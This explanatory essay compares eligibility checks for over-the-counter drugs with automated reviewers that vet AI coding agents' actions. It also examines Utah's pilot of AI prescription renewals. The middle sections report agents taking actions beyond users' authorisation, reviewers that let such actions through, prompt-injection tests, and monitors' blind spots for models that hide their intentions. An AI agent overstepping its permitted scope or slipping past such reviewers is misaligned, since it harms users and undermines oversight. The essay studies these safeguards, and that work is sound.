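Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes how people who answered an advertisement for a heart health study entered their medical details, cholesterol results and blood pressure into a web app. The app applied the American treatment guidelines and gave one of three answers: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use". It told 10,332 of the 12,624 people who completed the questionnaire not to use the drug.

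The others could book a video visit with a clinician, who did not know what they had typed. The clinician interviewed them and used verified laboratory and blood pressure results to make a separate decision, which the participants did not learn. Those who qualified could buy up to 90 days of tablets by post. Before each reorder, they had to answer a shorter questionnaire to check that the drug was still suitable.

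TACTiC included 1,196 people. The app's first answer matched the clinician's in 90.7 percent of cases and differed for about 111 people. By the end of treatment, agreement on the final outcome was 98.1 percent. LDL cholesterol fell by 35.5 percent on average. About 84 percent of participants had their cholesterol measured again, compared with 63 percent of users in CUSTOM. The reorder questionnaire may partly explain the difference, since it could block the next purchase and a printed label cannot. But TACTiC's participants also knew they would see a clinician again.

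The trial did not test whether the app was right to refuse 82 percent of the people who completed it, because only people who got one of the other two answers went on to see the clinician. TACTiC therefore provides little data for the part of the two-by-two table for self-selection studies that covers people who went without the drug. The trial data cannot be used to estimate how many of the 10,332 might have benefited.

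TACTiC had only one arm, according to US Cardiology Review's *ACC.24* (2024), so no group used an ordinary label. *Novel Web Tool Determines Consumer Eligibility for OTC Statin* (Halsey, 2024) reported that the trial lasted six months and that the researchers acknowledged that participants had to read English and have internet access. Only 4 percent had limited literacy, far fewer than a label study would normally recruit. Twenty-seven people had serious medical events, none of them related to the drug, but a trial of about 1,200 people could easily miss a serious reaction that affects one user in 4,000.

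An earlier study of the same approach, which Cleveland Clinic also described, better shows what happens when people enter wrong information. The app's answer matched the clinician's for 481 of 500 participants, and it wrongly cleared only three. Only 81 percent of participants gave answers that matched the clinician's on every question, so many mistakes evidently did not change the result. For example, a patient who misremembers their cholesterol by a few points usually stays on the same side of the limit.

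This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but neither study provides much evidence about lying, because the participants were volunteers who expected a clinician to interview them. A customer at home who gets "Do not use" might go back and type a lower blood pressure, and the trial gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

### Automated reviewers for coding agents

In 2026, AI developers released their own version of an electronic check, an automated reviewer that is a separate AI model from the agent. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls the one for its coding agent, Codex, Auto-review. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August.

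Anthropic described the process in March. Fixed rules first let through actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, a slower stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. If the action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and brings in the user.

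| Test | Error counted | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 810 of the 850 needless blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full system would stop about 17 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, so most of its blocks would still be mistakes. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong block.

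The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's own assessment of the 17 percent was sensible. The reviewer is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all the checks, but it may be a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

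### Comparing the reviewer with people

For its August article, Anthropic gave the reviewer the same dangerous commands it had given its paid testers. The testers had refused 13.6 percent of them, and the reviewer blocked 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only the reviewer caught, so readers can work out how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
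|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

A company that used both checks and stopped a command if either one objected would catch 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer catches alone. Adding a person like these testers after the software would therefore gain almost nothing. A more attentive person could do much better with the remaining 116, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

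A test with planted commands is closer to a self-selection study than to an actual use trial, which requires real work. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to an actual use trial is a comparison of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The sample also left out harm that the safety systems had not flagged, and a model did the grading. A randomised comparison would be more convincing, and software companies routinely run them.

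Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and documents could misdirect agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. Auto mode's reviewer can have added little protection, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no checks. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

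### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's system runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed area where it may read, edit and run programs freely. Only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary need approval. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, states that turning it on changes who reviews the approval requests but not the sandbox's limits.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration based on 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After a denial, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

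The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely obstructs users, but it is poor evidence of good judgement, because tired users approve nearly everything. Better evidence is that the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of invented cases in which the agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible.

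Trębacz and colleagues warn that the feature does not guarantee security and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. It also does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so the safety of those 9,280 actions depends entirely on where somebody set the sandbox's boundary.

### When nobody has stated the limit

The worst results come from researchers outside the companies. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine maintenance tasks, with requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The reviewer approved the agent's proposal to delete someone else's files, although the answer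 key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

Claude Code's reviewer allowed 54 percent of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's allowed 80 percent and Codex's allowed 93 percent. The three reviewers also blocked between 10 and 37 percent of the permitted actions. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers blocked a smaller share of forbidden actions than of permitted ones, though the samples were too small to distinguish this from chance. There was no good evidence that the reviewers could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones on these tasks.

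The reviewers don't deserve all the blame for this, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that forbade them was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating the limit, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Wrongly allowed: vague request | Wrongly allowed: limit stated | Wrongly blocked: vague request | Wrongly blocked: limit stated |
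|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter check normally blocks more of everything. Switching Claude Code's reviewer to a stronger model did not have this effect. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the slower stage and the software treats no answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134, much as a frightening drug label deters people from buying the drug.

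An automated reviewer's results also vary from one run to the next. With its usual model and the vague requests, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Such a reviewer therefore also needs repeated tests. A questionnaire that applies fixed limits to a cholesterol result doesn't, because the same number always gives the same answer. Its tests need to cover only whether people enter the right number and whether the limits are right.

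A reviewer may identify a breach of the limits and still allow it. With the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as both poorly authorised and medium risk, usually because the effect looked small or reversible. The equivalent for a drug questionnaire would be to record that a buyer was too young and approve the sale because the dose was low.

Stating the limits helped the agents even before any review. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94 percent of its tasks correctly, up from 25 percent. However, the limits were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. Real users will rarely write instructions that good.

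Anthropic's miss rate of 17 percent is compatible with the 54 percent that Yang and colleagues measured, because the two tests counted different cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were ones that a person had noticed and objected to, while the outside test counted any action beyond a limit that the user may never have mentioned. Readers therefore need to know who decided which actions were wrong before they can interpret a published miss rate.

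### Who tests the checks, and what happens when the user is wrong

| | Questionnaire for a medicine | Automated reviewer for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | The company, and the FDA reviews the results before sale | The developer, sometimes with hired testers, and academics after release |
| What counts as the right answer | A clinician's decision, in TACTiC | Users' approvals, staff judgements or a benchmark's answer key |
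| What it decides | Whether one person may buy one drug | Whether one action may go ahead, many times a day |
| What a refusal leads to | A doctor | Another attempt by the agent, then the user |

In both cases the company that wants to sell the product runs most of the tests. But the FDA can reject a drug company's application, and the company has to run the condition as approved. Anthropic and OpenAI can release a reviewer when they think it is good enough and change it the following week. This lets them fix weaknesses quickly. After outside testers found some in auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of their test attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. But a published error rate may describe a version that is no longer in use. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its comparison.

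AI developers could fairly easily add a check like the clinician's in TACTiC. An expert who has not seen the reviewer's decisions would judge a random sample of real actions, using the actual records of who owns each file and who can see it. The sample should include actions that the reviewer blocked and actions that never reached the reviewer, to avoid the gap in TACTiC.

Those records would also help with false information from users. A questionnaire relies on buyers to report their own blood pressure correctly, and an automated reviewer often relies on users to say correctly what belongs to them. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of the agent's tools, so it may have no way to know when a user wrongly claims a folder. Yang and colleagues tried giving reviewers more information in a common test procedure. When the request was vague,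 the extra information made no overall difference. Once the limit was stated, misses fell from 9 percent to 2 percent when reviewers saw the tools' output, and to 1 percent when they also saw current details such as the owner. They did not test what happens when the stated limit is wrong.

A developer can refuse to approve a few actions whatever the user says. Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the company, even on request. But the user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand without persuading anyone else, whereas someone whom the statin questionnaire turns away has to persuade a doctor, who can order a blood test.

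## The Utah pilot of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The pilot is designed to hand this routine decision from doctors to the AI system in stages, with less review by doctors at each one. That makes it the closest thing yet to a field trial of granting an AI system authority to act.

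American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for AI companies. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. As long as the company follows the agreed protocol, the state's licensing division will not act against it for letting the AI authorise renewals. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the office may extend it once for up to 12 more. Either the office or the company can end it at any time, for any reason.

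### From request to renewal

The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines, recent changes in health and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the AI judges a renewal appropriate, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment.

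The agreement lists 192 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, states that the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes paracetamol, omeprazole and lovastatin, the statin that FDA advisers repeatedly declined to release for over-the-counter sale. Including lovastatin is consistent with the advisers' decisions, because a doctor has already decided that it suits the patient who asks for a renewal, and the AI only has to notice whether something has changed. Most of the people who chose wrongly in Merck's trials would never have had a prescription to renew.

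The AI must escalate a case to a Utah-licensed physician when the case falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or raises a safety concern. It also escalates when information conflicts, for example when Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a physician. But if the software cannot read the label or match the name, the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a referral to a physician.

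An Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription in the first days of the pilot, but the system denied the request and transferred the reporter to a video chat (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

### Three phases, and 250 of what

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
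| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Axios, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fortune (2026) also gave 250 per medication category. The agreement, however, clearly sets the number at 250 patients overall, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. The most likely explanation is that Doctronic set itself a stricter rule than the state did, since Axios describes the count per class as the company's own requirement.

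The agreement sorts its 192 medicines into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and drugs that prevent blood clots. If Doctronic uses the same classes, its rule requires 2,250 reviews before renewals in every class are automated. The state's rule requires only 250 patients, an average of about 1.3 per medicine, so some medicines might not come up at all.

According to the company's account in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic will check 10 percent of phase two cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all. The state repeated in April that clinicians would have to review phase two prescriptions soon after the AI issued them. Doctronic may do more than the agreement requires, but it would need the state's written approval to do less.

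A regulator judging a drug label would also ask what score the AI must reach. The agreement names the measures for phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no target for any of them. The state has said only that the AI must show "consistent safety" before phase two. This leaves room for judgement, but nobody can say in advance which results would keep the AI in phase one.

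The pilot has stayed in phase one much longer than 250 patients would suggest. Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press article from July, that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in phase one around August, seven months after its launch. If the agreement's first 12 months began when it was signed, they ended in late October. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement or counts the year from the January launch.

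### What the physicians agreed with

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed both groups, an advantage over the TACTiC statin trial, in which no clinician saw the people the app turned away.

When the AI recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement to 97 percent. Physicians judged 69 percent of the AI's escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

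These definitions fit the two-by-two table used for self-selection studies reasonably well. The ranges come from using 91 or 97 percent.

| Per 100 requests | Safe to renew without a doctor | Needed a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 65.5 to 69.8 | 2.2 to 6.5 |
| AI escalated (28) | 8.7 | 19.3 |

On the 97 percent figure, the AI escalated about 90 percent of the cases that needed a doctor:

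19.3 / (19.3 + 2.2) = 0.90

On the 91 percent figure, it escalated only 75 percent of them:

19.3 / (19.3 + 6.5) = 0.75

The 91 percent figure is better for deciding whether the AI can work alone. A physician who wants a blood test before renewing has found a case that needs a physician, even if a colleague would have renewed without the test. The second review, which produced the 97 percent figure, could also raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because it covered only the cases that the first physician had doubted.

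We can estimate what the pilot might have found if a second physician had reviewed every recommendation, including those the first approved. Out of every 100 recommendations, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved about six of the other nine. Suppose the second physicians were as strict as the first and would also have approved 91 out of 100. Then they would have approved 85 of the 91 that the first had approved. If a renewal needed both physicians' approval, agreement would be 85 percent, and the AI's share of correctly escalated cases would fall to about 64 percent.

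On the same assumption, two physicians would agree with each other about 88 percent of the time. This is consistent with the finding in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides the state prepared for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the AI is no worse than a doctor at borderline cases, but weaker evidence about dangerous cases, which are too rare to affect an agreement rate much.

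The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. Utah could add an independent clinician interview like the one in TACTiC for a random sample of patients, at modest cost.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it escalates needlessly. Tuning could turn some of the 8.7 needless escalations into correct approvals, but unless the AI also gets better at telling the cases apart, it will turn some of the 19.3 justified escalations into wrong approvals. The state's AI office is in no hurry to reduce the overcaution, which it called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

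### The figures through September

In October 2026 the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, physicians flagged safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

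Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26 percent, far below the 72 percent of cases in which the AI recommended renewal. The two figures probably count different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI could make a recommendation, because the drug was not on the list, the identity check failed or the patient gave up. If so, the 72 percent covers only the requests that reached a recommendation, and the service saves fewer people a visit than that figure suggests.

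If the 13 flagged renewals were among the fewer than 600, they make up at least 2.2 percent of that total. The 97 percent figure implies that both physicians withheld approval in 3 percent of the earlier recommendations, so the later data look similar. Doctronic has described its results as 97 percent agreement with no adverse events. Both can be true despite the 13 safety flags, because the physicians were there to stop those renewals.

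Some of the flagged cases may have been minor. In its first months, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians on a published scale of medical risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the company was grading its own system, and the state has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to check the figures.

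### Zero events in 250 cases

No one had reported a serious safety incident when the state updated its page after about three months. A short calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. If a serious event occurs in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for small rates the answer is approximately:

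p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a serious event | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 28 (250 cases spread over nine drug classes) | 11% |
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1.2 percent would be alarming for routine renewals. Oskowitz suggested in January that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year, and that rate would mean 240 serious events among 20,000 patients. The true rate is probably far lower, but 250 cases without a serious event are too few to show this.

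The first row of the table is the best argument for counting renewals separately for each drug class. Two hundred and fifty uneventful renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence about the safety of renewing blood thinners. Doctronic's reported rule would lower the limit to 1.2 percent for each class, while the state's rule could leave it near 11 percent for the average class.

The rule also assumes that the cases test what we want to know. In phase one, a physician reviews the AI's renewals before they reach the pharmacy, so a clean record shows that the AI and the physician together are safe, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI would be safe alone. The errors that physicians stopped are more informative, and there were at least 13. A clean record also depends on patients and doctors noticing an injury, connecting it to the renewal and reporting it.

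Two hundred and fifty cases are also too few for a strict test of whether the AI escalates cases that need a doctor. At the rates in the state's data, between 54 and 65 of the 250 would need one. A 95 percent target requires 72 such cases, even if the AI misses none.

In phase three, reviewers will see even less. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and ten of them are wrong. If physicians review a random 5 percent, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that they see none of the ten. If they review 10 percent, the chance is about 35 percent. Reviewers would do better to sample heavily from blood thinners and lightly from vitamin D, both of which are on the list.

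### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

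The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it offered the board a role in examining the data. Perrone reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

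This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not address the board's main worry about renewals that no physician had assessed, which begin in phase two. Suspending phase one would also have stopped the collection of evidence needed to settle the disagreement.

The state's May memo addresses the objection more directly, by considering the quality of ordinary renewals. It notes that in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed. If the usual prescriber adds little to the safety of a renewal, replacing that prescriber makes renewals at most slightly less safe.

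The argument has the right form, but the memo concedes that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. It also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors, unlike the chatbot, talk to the patient in person, and that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease. Researchers could measure the missing baseline by giving the same set of difficult renewal requests to Doctronic's AI and to ordinary clinics, and counting how many dangerous ones each approves.

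The company's earlier evidence does not fill the gap. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. But urgent care mostly deals with new, short-lived problems, while a renewal depends on what has happened since the last visit, which the patient may not know.

### Blood tests the AI cannot see

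The most pointed criticism of the pilot concerns missing medical information. In August, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A chatbot can ask a patient whether they have had a kidney test, but the patient may not remember the result or may never have been told it.

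Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, whereas a full medical record might show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant or that a specialist told her last month to stop the drug. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or hold a free video visit before renewing, require it to encourage patients to accept one of these and record why they declined, or let it continue as before.

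The office chose encouragement over a strict requirement, reasoning that a requirement would burden people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate, and would add little safety because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. Neither reason is very strong. Patients without a doctor could have met the requirement with one free video visit. And in the same memo, the office asked for lab tests for four drugs on the list: current values before patients could get continued supplies of three drugs that prevent clots, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, also need blood tests for safe use.

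The memo's specific safeguards are better than the general argument. They would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before every refill of a clot-preventing drug such as apixaban, the chatbot would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The AI's authority to renew each patient's prescription would expire without these visits, so an error that the questions miss could not continue indefinitely. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug, and Fierce Healthcare counted 191 on the list.

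An AI agent in an office has the same problem when it has access to the invoice but not to the email cancelling the order. Telling the agent to escalate when in doubt does not help, because it has no reason for doubt. A developer has to decide which facts the agent must have before it acts, and make the software block the action when any are missing. The memo's requirement that laboratory values be on file before apixaban is released is a rule of this kind.

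### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and malpractice insurance. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal spreads responsibility across the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state, the pharmacy and a patient who clicked through the terms of service.

The agreement contributes to this by protecting a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient from disciplinary action for relying on the AI. It also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, who might need them to prove what the chatbot asked. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance.

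Doctronic's terms of service discouraged lawsuits by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. The state's slides for the board list updated terms among the pilot's improvements, but Jaiswal and colleagues were still criticising the terms at the end of August.

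Liability also affects how much we can trust Doctronic to decide how cautious the system should be. The company earns more when its service approves more renewals. If it also has to pay for the harm from wrong approvals, it has a financial reason to keep some of those needless escalations.

### Whether the pilot helps patients

The argument for accepting any added risk is that some people miss doses because renewing a prescription is difficult. The state cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, in which he included being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals don't lower the drug's price or help people who stop because of side effects or forget their tablets.

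In a New England Journal of Medicine article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, Gerke and colleagues ask whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem. The state does not yet have an answer. Three months into the pilot, it had only anecdotes about benefits, such as service in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

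Even then, the benefit will be hard to measure, because patients choose whether to use the service. People who remember to renew online may be more careful with their medicines than average, or they may have no doctor and have been about to run out. The state acknowledges this self-selection bias. Since phase one limits how many people the service can handle, the state could offer places by lottery and compare how many winners and losers still had their medicine six months later.

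### Expansion before phase two

Utah announced more pilots in October 2026, when no one had yet reported that Doctronic's pilot had left phase one. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the new pilots extend from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and have outside evaluators. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

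The acne pilot gives an AI system a harder task than renewing prescriptions. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, with doctors still reviewing every case. With a first prescription, no earlier doctor has decided that the drug suits the patient, so the results from renewals only partly apply. Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes with a mild skin cream do little harm, though some acne drugs are dangerous in pregnancy.

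Using the outside evaluators is better than having Doctronic's physicians grade Doctronic's AI. The evaluators could go beyond the company's figures, for example by adding clearly unsafe renewals to the queue and counting how many the physicians stop.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after it has been accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did. The agreement partly guards against this, since Doctronic needs written approval to change its proposal. But the approved proposal includes regular updates to the AI, and the count of 250 patients does not restart after an update. Physicians could therefore review 250 renewals by one version of the AI before a different version is released.

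### A residency for software

The state's slides for the medical board describe one possible next step after the pilots, in which an AI system would be licensed somewhat like a physician. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency," and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for a licensing framework, on the grounds that standards for doctors emerged to protect patients from uneven training.

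Counting supervised hours is a poor way to decide when to give an AI agent authority, even though a medical residency is a set period of supervised work. A resident who works for three years will meet a wide range of patients at a human pace. An agent could process thousands of renewals in an hour, or spend a hundred hours on the same few tasks in one office. Running several copies of the agent at once would also reach any total of hours sooner, without necessarily exposing them to anything new.

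Utah counts patients rather than renewals, which is better because each patient brings a somewhat different case. According to Pavelle, many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, and ten renewals for one patient are less informative than one renewal for each of ten patients. A developer testing a coding agent should likewise count projects or users as well as commands, since 250 commands might all come from one afternoon's work on one program.

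With some changes, the staged approach could also be used for AI agents that handle invoices, refunds or file deletions. Each type of action would have its own count and a target set beforehand. Reviewers would judge a share of the cases without seeing the agent's decision, and the count would restart whenever the developer changed the model. After a failure, that type of action would return to the previous phase. The Utah agreement has no such provision, although the state can cancel the whole pilot.

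Phase two, in which physicians review renewals after the fact, is hard to apply to most other agents. It works for renewals because the harm from a wrong one usually builds up over days or weeks. A physician who reviews a renewal the same evening can still call the pharmacy, and the patient has probably taken one tablet at most. The agreement sets no deadline for the review, though, and a physician who waits a month has lost most of that advantage. With an email or a bank transfer, even a review five minutes later may be too late. A developer could hold such actions for an hour before they take effect, or skip phase two and go straight from reviewing every action to reviewing a large sample, though reviewing a sample can only prevent later mistakes.

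## Monitoring after release and taking permission back

After a switch, millions of people may use a medicine, most of them without a doctor monitoring them. Post-switch surveillance means collecting evidence of any harm or misuse that follows. Regulators use reports of adverse events (harm that follows a drug's use, whether or not the drug caused it), calls to poison centres, sales figures, and cohort studies, which follow the same people over time. If the harm or misuse is serious enough, regulators can reduce pack sizes or make the drug prescription-only again. An AI developer can revoke an agent's permission much faster, but only after someone notices the harm.

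### Reports of harm

The Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act, a 2006 US law, requires the company named on a drug's label to tell the FDA about serious adverse events within 15 business days of hearing about them. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities. The company must report even if it doubts that its drug was responsible, and the label must carry an address or telephone number where people can report a problem. The law covers nonprescription drugs that don't have their own FDA approval. Companies selling approved drugs, including most switched drugs, already had reporting duties.

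These duties begin only when someone contacts the company, and most people never do. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an analysis by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting as high as 94 percent. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that doctors, patients and others report only 5 to 10 percent of reactions, but treats the true extent as unknown.

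Three figures in the hospital review show why a regulator could not correct for this by multiplying every count by the same factor.

| Reaction | Cases | Share reported | Cases per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 674 | 4% | 25 |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, often to drugs given around surgery | 80 | 47.5% | 2.1 |
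| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% | 1.4 |

All three reactions are serious, so severity alone does not get a reaction reported. The correction factors in the first and third rows differ eighteenfold, although the reactions are similar in kind.

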